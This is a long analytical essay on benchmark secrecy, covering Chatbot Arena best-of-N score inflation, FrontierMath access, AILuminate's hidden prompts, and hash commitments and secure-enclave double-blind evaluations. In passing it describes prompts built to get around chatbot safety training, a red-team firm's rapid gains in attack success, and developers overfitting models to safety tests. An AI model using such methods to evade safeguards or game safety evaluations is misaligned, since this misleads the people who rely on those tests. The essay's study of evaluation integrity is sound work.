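Scale has said more about Meta than about its annotators. Lennon and Levinson (2025), in *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, write that Scale remains independent and won't give Meta access to its internal systems or its customers' confidential information. In Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), the interim chief executive said that Meta had no preferential access to anything. These assurances cover leaks to Meta, but a grader's tastes can favour a customer without any leak.

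Scale comes closest to answering Bansal and Maini in the rules for SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, promises that Scale will never sell or share data from the past 60 days that is of the same kind as the live leaderboard's, but this leaves Scale free to sell older data. The voters are contributors on Outlier, Scale's platform for recruiting people to produce training data, so annotators and graders overlap by design. In Scale's favour, the contributors come from more than 100 countries, vote on conversations they chose to have, and can decline to vote. In 2024, Scale also said it planned to have trusted third parties help review its work, but the main Scale Labs page doesn't name any.

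If Scale published its prompts, anyone with its training data could check whether the two overlap. Outsiders would also need the responses and scores to check the graders' preferences.

### Chatbot Arena and the best of 27 scores

Chatbot Arena is more open than SEAL, and partly for that reason, researchers know more about its faults. Visitors to the site type a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength π and assumes that system *i* beats system *j* with probability

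P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

On the leaderboard's scale, a system that is 22 points ahead of another should win about 53% of their contests.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied mostly public records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also scraped 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 and collected the models' answers to questions about their identity, which helped identify the developers of unnamed models. The researchers disclose that most of them worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

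"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model at once and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision. Google tested ten, and no academic laboratory tested any. Some developers' models also appeared far more often than others. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of all contests, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. A developer whose models appear more often receives more of the users' prompts and can train on them.

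Publishing only the best score from several versions of a model inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer submits identical copies of one model, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 11 points, which is close to the error in Singh and colleagues' own test scores. The expected gain is 11 points multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of copies.

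| Copies tested | Factor | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

If the model's true score is 1,050, a developer that tests 27 copies can expect to publish a score of about 1,072. Singh and colleagues tested two copies of a Cohere model on the real site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

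LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that this gap is within the normal margin of error. That is right, but a developer that can discard the lower score still benefits from the error. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says that it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. This roughly fits the calculation above, because more votes mean smaller errors.

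They also reject a study's claim that private testing can add 100 points, because it came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores themselves. The study gives inconsistent figures for this gain, saying in one passage that ten versions add about 100 points and in another that 20 versions add about 50.

New votes remove luck, but not the advantage a model gains from being tailored to the people who vote. Meta later acknowledged that it had entered a version of Llama 4 optimised for the leaderboard, according to The Decoder. The ordinary version scored much worse.

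LMArena denies favouring large developers. It says that anyone may test as many versions as its capacity allows, that its policy has been public since March 2024, and that it helped Cohere test nine models. It shows the best models more often because users prefer them. It also says that open models account for 40.9% of the leaderboard and that the study put the figure at 8.8%. These figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. The study attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to models whose weights anyone can download, a total of 38.6%.

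The operators promised some changes. If a developer has tested more than ten versions in parallel, they will mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues want stricter rules, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time.

Picking the best score could also change a compliance grade. Suppose a chatbot violates the fraud test's rule on 3.5% of all fraud prompts, compared with 2.0% for the reference system. Its ratio is 1.75, so it should get a "Fair". If its developer pays for ten runs, each with a different set of 1,000 hidden prompts, the lowest violation rate will average about 2.6%. The developer can then advertise a "Good", based on a ratio of 1.3.

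Publishing every run would prevent this, though publishing only the prompts wouldn't. The study still supports openness, because Singh and colleagues relied heavily on records the operators had released. Outsiders can't do a comparable audit of SEAL's private tests, so the lack of a similar scandal there isn't very reassuring.

### The FrontierMath dispute

A test hidden from the public can still be open to a company whose models it tests. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI announced in November 2024 and kept mostly private. In December, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems for it hadn't known about the funding.

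In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, wrote on an online forum that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions and had agreed verbally not to train on them. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and Epoch should have pushed harder to tell its contributors. Epoch was also setting aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive, to check for memorisation.

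The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, and no public evidence shows that it trained on the problems. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems, and the released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested in December. But outsiders had neither the problems nor the December answers, so they couldn't work out how much each factor contributed to the difference.

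If Epoch had published the problems, every developer would have had the access that only OpenAI had. Supporters of secret tests can fairly respond that the contract caused the trouble, and that Epoch could have avoided this by naming its funder at the start and keeping the solutions to itself.

### Replies to the contamination objection

Advocates of publication have to explain how a test stays useful once developers have read it. One reply is that test makers can keep replacing the items. Wohnig and colleagues propose a system, PeerBench, that permanently retires a fixed share of its questions after each round and publishes them for inspection. This gives up part of the case for publication, because every question is still secret when it is used for scoring.

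A maker that publishes everything and only adds new items gets much less protection. Suppose the makers of the fraud test add 500 new prompts to the 1,000 old ones. A chatbot that has memorised refusals to all the old prompts but fails on 4% of the new ones violates the rule 20 times in 1,500, or 1.3% of the time. Its ratio is 0.67, which earns a "Good". On the new prompts alone, its ratio would be 2.0, a "Fair".

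New items may also resemble the old ones. Chatbot Arena's users write prompts every day, but 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received from the site in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model, with data from the site making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training mix. They compared each version with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site. The versions' win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% respectively, while scores on MMLU fell slightly as the share of site data grew. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to the live site. The experiment still suggests that a developer can overfit to a type of prompt without seeing the next set.

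Replacing safety test items is also expensive. Developers can block tricks they read about, so a published prompt for getting around a chatbot's safety training may soon stop working. Test makers therefore need skilled people to keep inventing new tricks. If those people run out of ideas, later rounds become easier and chatbots appear to be getting safer.

Another reply is to publish the items and try to detect training on them. Benchmark makers who can't see the training data can test for this by hiding one of the options in a multiple-choice question and asking the model to supply it. Wohnig and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 supplied the hidden option for 57% of the MMLU questions it was given, far more than it could have got right by guessing.

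This kind of detection works poorly on refusals. If a tester gives a chatbot half of a fraud prompt and asks for the rest, the chatbot may decline because the request looks harmful, whether or not it has seen the prompt. Refusing the full prompt doesn't show whether it has seen it either, because it would probably refuse a new prompt in the same words. Testers could compare its refusal rates on published and unpublished prompts, as they can with a practice set, but that would require keeping some prompts secret, which full publication was meant to avoid.

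The most ambitious reply is to publish a program that generates new items for each test. NIST already does this for cryptographic software. Under its Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol, a developer or laboratory declares which algorithms a product supports. NIST's server then sends newly generated inputs and checks the product's outputs against the correct ones. In some tests, the product has to feed each output back in as the next input thousands of times, so that a small mistake spreads. NIST publishes both the protocol and the server's code. The results matter because US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive data need validated products.

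Reading the code doesn't help a developer cheat. A common type of encryption key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so no product could store the answers in advance, and the practical way to pass is to implement the algorithm correctly. Makers of some AI tests can take a similar approach, such as by publishing a template for a mathematics problem and drawing new numbers each time. Bansal and Maini cite research in which models did significantly worse on altered GSM8K problems than on the originals.

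Safety prompts lack both features that make NIST's method work. No algorithm computes the right response to a request for help with a scam, so the test still depends on a fallible grader. The range of prompts is also much narrower. A generator that combines 12 scams, 30 organisations to impersonate and 20 cover stories can produce only 7,200 prompts, and a developer could train on all of them. Its chatbot would then do well on every test drawn from the generator but might still help with a scam that isn't among the 12.

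Benchmark makers could have a language model write more varied prompts, but the difficulty would then vary from one test to the next. And if the generator is good at finding prompts that get around a chatbot's safety training, publishing it would give criminals an unlimited supply of them.

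## The case for secret items and a public design

A developer that wants to train for the invented fraud test needs its 1,000 prompts, but a critic who suspects that the test leaves out phone-payment scams needs only the list of scams the makers set out to cover. Truong and colleagues use this difference to propose a compromise, keeping a benchmark's items secret but publishing its design.

Supporters also expect public designs to make private tests easier to compare. A chatbot may rank near the top of one private test's leaderboard and near the bottom of another's. A buyer who can read both designs may find that one test covers fraud and the other covers self-harm.

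It is less clear whether scoring methods should be secret or public. Truong and colleagues conclude from Chatbot Arena that benchmark makers should hide the formula for adding up scores, because developers can exploit a formula they know, but they end by listing scoring methods among the things to publish. The evidence from Chatbot Arena better supports publishing them, since Meta could have published the best of its 27 scores without seeing the formula.

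### The SAT, face recognition and HELM

The SAT, an American university entrance exam, is the closest model for the compromise. The College Board, which runs it, keeps questions that are still in use confidential and forbids students to disclose them. It publishes the test's specifications and the reasons behind them, along with studies of how well scores predict university grades in different demographic groups. A university can check those predictions without seeing the questions, because it has its own students' scores and grades.

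Nobody can do this easily for a safety benchmark. A buyer can't look up how many people a chatbot with a "Good" grade later helped to commit fraud, since only the developer has the conversations and fraudsters don't report their successes. Comparing benchmarks with each other is a weaker substitute. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two ideas from psychology to 56 of them. Tests of the same trait should broadly agree (convergent validity), and tests of different traits shouldn't agree too closely (discriminant validity). If the fraud test ranked chatbots much like a mathematics exam does, but very differently from another test about scams, it would probably be measuring general ability. An outsider can make this comparison for a hidden test if its makers publish enough scores.

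Truong and colleagues acknowledge one flaw in the comparison with the SAT. A student remembers only a few questions, but a tester has to send every prompt in full to a commercial chatbot, whose developer could store them all. Truong and colleagues conclude that AI benchmarks need stricter secrecy than the SAT and a steady supply of new items.

NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test avoids this exposure. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on photographs that it often keeps secret even after the evaluation is over. NIST publishes its protocols, along with how often each algorithm wrongly matches photographs of different people and how often it fails to match photographs of the same person. In 2019 it also reported how race, age and sex affect the results.

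Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, and Truong and colleagues rate the test's design as only moderately public. They attribute the test's good reputation partly to NIST being a government agency with no commercial stake in the outcome. A private benchmark maker can't gain that status by publishing more documents.

Stanford's HELM is stronger than NIST on breadth and openness. It covers 42 scenarios, measures seven aspects of performance and publishes its prompts, responses and scoring code, though it withholds some medical items to comply with privacy rules. Truong and colleagues admire the design but consider the published prompts a risk. None of their examples fully combines secret items with a public design.

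### What outsiders can check without the items

Hiding the items stops outsiders from rerunning a test. In principle they can still criticise its design, write new items to the same specification or inspect the records of the original run.

Outsiders can criticise a benchmark's design effectively even when its items are secret. M-GATE tests grammar and translation in 30 languages. Its items are private, and only unscored examples are public. But Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) publish their rules for choosing the languages, which require a settled written standard. They left out Kurdish because it has two competing standards, and they admit that such choices can be politically sensitive. A Kurdish linguist can dispute that decision without seeing any test sentences.

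Checking a score by writing new items is harder. Suppose an outsider writes 1,000 new fraud prompts, and the chatbot that scored 2.4% on the official test violates the rule on 3.4% of them. The official score may be wrong, or the new prompts may be harder. Running the reference system on the new prompts helps tell which. If its rate rises from 2.0% to 2.8%, the chatbot's ratio is still about 1.2 and it keeps its "Good" rating. This works only if the makers name the reference system and outsiders can run it. Even then, 1,000 prompts are too few to detect any but large errors.

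Writing new items can't show whether an old one was faulty, for example because a bank employee might reasonably have written the prompt. Finding such a fault requires reading the original prompts, either directly or in the records. Anyone with enough money and skill can write new items, but they still need the makers' permission to inspect the records.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) would require more disclosure. Benchmark makers could meet part of that requirement by publishing a table of which systems passed each numbered prompt, without the prompts' text. Outsiders could then look for suspicious patterns, such as a prompt that only the safest systems fail.

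### How AILuminate divides its prompts

MLCommons' AILuminate is the fullest example in AI safety of combining secret items with a public design, though it grew out of an open benchmark. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, released all 43,090 prompts in that benchmark and warned readers not to use it to judge real systems. Because the prompts would be public, they left out specialised terms that might have helped criminals, which made the test weaker. They expected to hide part of later versions so that developers couldn't train on everything, although they recognised that this might reduce trust. They considered withholding a random portion of the prompts or publishing the prompts after a delay of perhaps six months.

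For version 1.0, Ghosh and colleagues describe two sets of 12,000 prompts, drawn at random from one pool. Developers can get the practice set on request, while the official set stays confidential. Each set has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, which range from violent crime to financial advice without a disclaimer. The imagined users are all malicious or vulnerable. Some ask directly, and others try a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve, to rotate into the official set and to check for overfitting.

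Drawing the practice and secret sets from one pool makes them about equally hard without careful matching. If the prompts are independent, the two scores of a system that violates the rules 2% of the time should be within about 0.35 percentage points of each other 19 times out of 20. A much better score on the practice set would be evidence that the system had memorised practice items.

The design is public too. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* introduces a document that defines the users, the hazards and the rules for judging responses. A reader can find weaknesses in these rules without seeing an official prompt. For example, medical advice passes with a suitable disclaimer, and graders must ignore its accuracy.

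Readers can also learn that the benchmark leaves out expert attackers, which is a large omission. Ghosh and colleagues report that, in a study for MLCommons, the testing company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement.

MLCommons' *Technical Users* page lists four versions of the test. The two offline versions use an open-source grader such as Llama Guard, and the two online ones use AILuminate's secret grader.

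| Test | Prompts | What it reveals | May the result be published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, open to all | Sample prompts and a rough score | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000, under MLCommons' licence | The full practice set and an approximate score | No |
| Online practice | 12,000, under MLCommons' licence | A close estimate of the official score | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | The official grades | Yes |

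MLCommons gives conflicting accounts of where its public demo prompts come from. Ghosh and colleagues write that they are a tenth of the practice set, but the page for technical users describes them as a random tenth of the official test. Either way, there would be 1,200 of them. The page may be wrong, since it also lists all 12,000 official prompts as confidential.

If the page is right, a tenth of the official answers are to public prompts, which are easy to prepare for. A chatbot with a ratio of 1.6 should get a "Fair", but if it had memorised refusals to the public prompts and the reference system hadn't, its ratio would fall to 1.44 and it would get a "Good". MLCommons could easily confirm whether the page is right.

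### Retiring worn-out prompts

A hidden set also becomes less useful when every good system passes it. During 2026, MLCommons is building a Continuous Prompt Stewardship System, which will retire prompts based on how well they perform instead of on a fixed schedule. A prompt may need retiring if it no longer separates safer systems from less safe ones, or if its results increasingly correlate with those of other prompts. Whenever prompts are added or removed, the system will recheck the balance of hazards, difficulty and language, and any gaps will determine which prompts are commissioned next.

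The plan draws on item response theory, which exam boards use to work out what each question contributes. In a common version, the chance that a system passes an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is how safe the system is overall, *b* is how hard the item is and *a* is how sharply the item separates systems. For example, one system might be a unit above the item's difficulty and another a unit below. If *a* is 2, they pass 88% and 12% of the time, so the result is good evidence of which is safer. If *a* is 0.3, they pass 57% and 43% of the time, and the result is mostly noise. If *a* is negative, safer systems fail more often, which usually means something is wrong with the item.

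The makers can find some faults in secret items from the scores alone, which partly answers the complaint that nobody outside can find such faults. But statistics about existing prompts would not show that the fraud test had left out a whole type of scam.

The method is also hard to use on safety benchmarks. An exam board has thousands of students, while a benchmark has far fewer systems, and most of them pass nearly every item. If 50 systems each violate the rules on 2% of prompts, an average of one system fails each prompt. One failure is too few to estimate *a* with any confidence, so MLCommons may have to judge groups of similar prompts together.

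Even a reliable estimate wouldn't show why a prompt had stopped distinguishing between systems. The prompt may have leaked, or chatbots may have become safer. Retiring a leaked prompt makes sense, but if chatbots have become safer, a buyer might want to keep the prompt in case a later model gets worse. Replacing easy prompts with hard ones also makes the test harder. Grading against a reference system partly offsets this if MLCommons retests the reference system on the new prompts.

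The plan also gives every prompt a provenance record of who wrote it, when and how, and why MLCommons included it. Such records would have been useful for version 1.0, whose 24,000 prompts MLCommons now calls "human-authored". Ghosh and colleagues asked suppliers to record whether a language model had generated any part of a prompt, so some use of models was evidently acceptable. This matters because a model may find prompts that it helped to write unusually easy or hard. Toloka, which worked on the dataset, had six weeks to deliver it, according to the company's *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons*.

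MLCommons staff, volunteers from member organisations, vetted members of the public and hired specialists will all write prompts. This should produce more varied prompts than a few contractors could, but more people will know some of the official ones. Employees of Google and Meta helped to develop AILuminate, and the first round of results included both companies' systems. Truong and colleagues cite research by Bechavod and others in which groups that pool what they know about a hidden rule learn to meet it better than groups with less information. MLCommons plans a qualification process for contributors, which could also keep people from writing official prompts for tests of their employer's systems.

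### AILuminate's score for longevity

MLCommons supports its approach with scores from BenchRisk, a project that rates benchmarks. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) identified 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users and 196 measures against them. They scored 26 benchmarks from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including longevity, which is meant to capture how well a benchmark will hold up over time. On longevity, AILuminate scored 75, the private version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, scored 52, and no other benchmark scored above 28. MLCommons gives the median as 5, but the median of the published scores is 5.5.

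A benchmark earns points for precautions. For example, McGregor and colleagues give a severity of 0.8 to the risk that developers can run a test as often as they like, and initially assume it will happen. AILuminate doesn't offer its official test on demand, which they estimate makes the problem 70% less likely. This reduces the risk from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points before rescaling. These estimates are expert judgements. When five reviewers separately scored a test of social bias, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 measures.

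MLCommons calls BenchRisk "independent", which is misleading. Six of its eleven authors also wrote the AILuminate paper: Sean McGregor, Vassil Tashev, Chris Knotz, Kongtao Chen, Alicia Parrish and Heather Frase. The project began in MLCommons' working groups with a list of problems in version 0.5 and fixes for them. AILuminate was the second benchmark it scored. McGregor and colleagues disclose the shared authorship beside the scores. They warn that their method may favour benchmarks they scored early, though they expect another effect to count against those benchmarks.

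The overlap probably doesn't explain most of the 70-point gap, because BenchRisk gives many of its longevity points for confidentiality, and AILuminate hides its official prompts while most of the other benchmarks publish theirs. Since the score rewards confidentiality directly, it can't show that confidentiality makes a benchmark last. McGregor and colleagues looked for evidence of that in seven benchmarks and found that scores on the private ARC-AGI test had risen most slowly, but they consider seven far too few to support a conclusion. ARC-AGI's makers suspect that developers overfitted to the private test anyway, over about 10,000 evaluations in four years.

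### Training on the practice set

A drawback of drawing the practice and official prompts from one pool is that they share suppliers, hazards and styles, so a developer that trains on one set is also preparing for the other. Comparing the two scores won't expose this, because both will rise together. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five types of contamination and argues that a private test set deals with only one.

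The problem may be worse if many prompts are variations on a theme. Ghosh and colleagues let suppliers produce variants of a "seed" prompt, as long as the variants weren't essentially the same. Suppose every seed had four variants and MLCommons split them at random between the two sets. An official prompt would then have at least one other variant of the same seed in the practice set 88% of the time. Keeping all the variants of a seed in the same set would prevent this.

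MLCommons' rules on training are also hard to reconcile. The rules for version 0.5 forbade developers to train directly on the benchmark. For version 1.0, Ghosh and colleagues report that a licence, but no signed agreement, forbids training on the sample prompts. The demo prompts, however, are under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse for almost any purpose with credit. MLCommons also recommends the offline practice test for "iterative in-house alignment", which seems to encourage developers to adjust a model until it passes.

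Defenders of the practice set can reply that it is partly meant for this. A developer that runs the 12,000 practice prompts, reads the responses that fail and fixes their causes has made its chatbot safer. And if it picks the version that does best on the practice prompts, its official score will include only the gains that carry over to the official prompts, not any luck in that choice.

Any improvement that carries over may still be specific to AILuminate, whose prompts come from contractors instead of recorded conversations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate. It also notes that every model tested became less safe when testers used prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Such attacks are harder for any system, so this result doesn't prove overfitting. A fairer check would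 use ordinary harmful requests from writers who had never worked for MLCommons. If a chatbot did much worse on those requests than on AILuminate's, relative to the reference system, its developer had probably trained for AILuminate's pool of prompts.

### The ban on unofficial results

Outsiders could make some of these checks with the practice set, but they may not be allowed to share what they find. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* "strictly" prohibit publishing any AILuminate test results except official ones that MLCommons has published. A system's owner may discuss practice results internally if it labels them unofficial. The guidelines also forbid comparing AILuminate results with those of other benchmarks.

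Suppose a university runs a chatbot on all 12,000 practice prompts and finds twice as many violations as the chatbot's official grade implies. The result would be worth knowing whether the official run was faulty or the chatbot had changed since then, but the university couldn't publish it under the guidelines.

The ban does have a good purpose. Without it, a developer could train on the practice prompts, run the test twenty times and advertise the best result under AILuminate's name. Readers might not notice the word "practice". Meta's use of 27 versions on Chatbot Arena shows that this is a realistic worry.

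MLCommons could deal with this through a narrower rule that forbids companies to advertise unofficial results but lets independent researchers publish theirs, with a clear label and a full account of the method. This would put no official prompts at risk. The scope of the present ban is also unclear. The MLCommons page for technical users marks the results of all three unofficial tests as not publishable, but its description of the online practice test rules out only publication with MLCommons' name and trademark. MLCommons might find it hard to stop a researcher who used the 1,200 open prompts and described them factually from publishing results, but anyone who wants the full practice set has to accept MLCommons' own licence.

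Lifting the ban wouldn't make the official grades fully reproducible. A researcher working offline would have a different grader, which might be why their score differed from the official one. Sending thousands of harmful prompts to a commercial chatbot can also trigger the developer's defences against abuse. MLCommons avoids this through agreements with developers, which most researchers don't have.

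*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues that relying on a trusted third party in this way protects the data but creates a black box and a bottleneck. AILuminate's public design makes it less of a black box than Scale's private leaderboards, but every official grade still depends on MLCommons running the test and reporting the result honestly.

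## The case for replacing trust with cryptography and secure hardware

Some researchers want outsiders to be able to check a secret test without having to trust its makers on everything. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifiable audits and the protection of evaluation data among the field's unsolved problems. Several cryptographic tools now solve parts of these problems. They range from a 64-character string that is free to publish to proofs that take most of an hour for a single word.

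### Publishing a fingerprint of the items

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. If someone changes one comma in the invented fraud test's 1,000 prompts, SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The organisation could therefore publish the string before testing starts and release the prompts when it retires them. Anyone could then hash the released prompts and check whether the result matches the published string. Cryptographers call the published string a commitment. *Design and Analysis of Secure Exam Protocols* (2015) explains that a commitment binds someone to a value that stays secret until they reveal it.

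A match proves that the organisation had chosen those exact prompts by the time it published the string. If a favoured customer's chatbot did badly on prompts about false refunds and the organisation quietly replaced them, the new set wouldn't match the published string. A commitment would also suit the sealed exam that *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes, in which the organisers publish the tasks and scoring scripts after the results.

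*MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, already publishes a commitment to its 1,200 hidden items. It also publishes hashes of the software that contains the wording and the grader, so a tester can't change a score by altering the grader unnoticed. A program generates the items from a secret key, so if they leak, a new key can produce a new set.

A commitment to a set of prompts doesn't show that the tester ran them, graded the responses correctly or kept the prompts from a favoured developer. A hash of the FrontierMath problems would have matched even though OpenAI had seen many of them. A tester could also publish several commitments and later open the most convenient one. If the prompts are too dangerous ever to release, the public can't check the match.

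Hashes can even give items away if the items are easy to guess. If a generator can produce only 7,200 fraud prompts and the organisation publishes a separate hash of each one it uses, a developer can hash all 7,200 and see which match. The usual remedy is to mix in a long random number, called a salt, before hashing:

commitment = SHA-256(salt ‖ hash of the item)

The symbol ‖ means the two strings are joined end to end. Without the salt, the developer can't test its guesses. The tester reveals an item and its salt together.

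Replacing prompts with hashes in the records of a run doesn't hide the prompts either. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) stored only hashes of a restricted benchmark's questions, but a check before release found 5,669 matches with the question text in 198 files, because the models had restated the questions in their reasoning. A chatbot would reveal a fraud prompt in the same way by explaining why it won't write a fake text message from a bank.

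### Opening a random sample

Outsiders may want to inspect some items before the tester retires the whole set. If the tester picks the sample, it can pick good items. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a method, NoCherry, that prevents this.

The tester makes a salted hash of every item, signs the list of hashes and registers it with several independent servers. It must then reveal the items selected using a random number published after registration. The number comes from a randomness beacon, a network that no single party controls and that publishes a new number every three seconds. Anyone can repeat the selection and confirm that the revealed items match their hashes.

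The chance of catching a fault depends mostly on how many faults there are. If the fraud test has 1,000 prompts and the tester must reveal 100 of them, the chances are as follows.

| Faulty prompts in the set | Chance that the sample contains at least one | The same chance if the tester secretly makes five draws and shows the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Under 0.01% |
| 10 | 65% | 12% |
| 50 | Over 99% | 98% |

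The tester could get extra draws by registering the same prompts in five different orders. To prevent this, the tester and the auditors agree on a name for the audit beforehand, and each server accepts only one list under that name. Afterwards, the auditors also ask the servers which list they hold, so the tester can't abandon a bad draw and blame a technical failure. This works if at least one of the servers the auditors require is honest.

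A hired panel could also inspect a sample of the test items, but the public would have to trust whoever chose the sample. Karamuk and colleagues make this objection to *TRUCE* (2024), an earlier private-benchmark design in which the auditor picks the items.

NoCherry covers only the items on the list. A tester could leave its worst prompts off, or run the real test with different ones. Reviewers still have to recognise faults, and every revealed prompt needs a replacement. The current version is not yet in production, but its developers plan to use it for a video benchmark run by several institutions.

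### A test in which neither side sees the other's secret

Commitments don't stop a developer from seeing the prompts when they reach its servers, and testers usually rely on the developer's promise not to keep them. The alternative is for the developer to give testers the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. According to *Double Blind Evals*, no outside tester is known to have received a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark.

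On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that avoided both. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) names four partners: MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the non-profit OpenMined, and AVERI, a research institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial involving Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing confidential material.

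The model and the prompts are loaded into a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate temporary key, uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. The computer's owner could open the case and read the memory, but would find only encrypted data.

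Encryption doesn't protect the prompts if the software inside the enclave sends them to the developer. The machine therefore hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up, and the chip signs the list of hashes to produce an attestation. Each party compares these hashes with those of the software it has agreed to and sends its data only if they all match. It also supplies a fresh random number for the attestation to include, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new.

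A matching hash identifies the software but doesn't show what it does. The design therefore uses reproducible builds, in which the source code is public and anyone who compiles it gets exactly the same file. A tester can read the code, compile it and know what hash to expect. A single honest person who rebuilds the software can expose a substituted program. The lowest layers of a chip's software are closed source, so both parties have to trust the manufacturer for those.

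Both sides may also want to hide their code, because the developer's code for running the model and the tester's code for analysing responses can contain trade secrets. *Double Blind Evals* relies on the fact that even secret code consists of small, ordinary operations. Each side can black out parts of its code, and a program called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave.

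When the parties submit their code, they choose whether one or both will receive the result. OpenMined's PySyft software then shows each side the other's redacted code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved. One party has to launch the enclave and pay for it, so that party can also switch it off.

### What the pilot tested and what it published

AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, on prompts from AILuminate's reserve set that no model had processed before. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The model ran in Google's cloud on a single NVIDIA H100 AI chip. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and had its own staff grade them. Singapore's institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's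 *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses in either test.

None of the partners published a score. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) states that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The pilot shows that the method can run on a commercial model, but it gave buyers no information about whether Gemini is safe.

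An enclave can't make a developer publish a bad result. A developer could run ten double-blind tests, receive all the results in confidence and release only the best, much as Meta did with its 27 versions on Chatbot Arena. For a test used to show compliance, the parties would have to agree before the run to publish the score, whatever it is.

AVERI was also less detached from the test than an ordinary auditor would be. MINT Research reports that it took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from several developers, including Google DeepMind. Its representatives had served on the MLCommons working groups that wrote AILuminate's hazards and rules. AVERI might not run such tests in future, since its founder, Miles Brundage, said in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) that it wasn't interested in conducting audits itself.

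Computing overhead is unlikely to limit the method's use. *Double Blind Evals* puts it at under 5%, based on NVIDIA's own measurements, and reports that most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one chip, while the largest models need many, and the method has not yet been extended to encrypted clusters of chips.

### How much the pilot still relied on Google

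*Double Blind Evals* acknowledges that the pilot fell short of its design. Running the model with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work for the project, so AVERI knowingly accepted some proprietary code that it couldn't inspect and that syft-restrict couldn't check against the approved list.

Outsiders also can't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build needs private signing keys. The source code is open, and Google publishes the expected hashes. Google's own services sign and verify the attestation.

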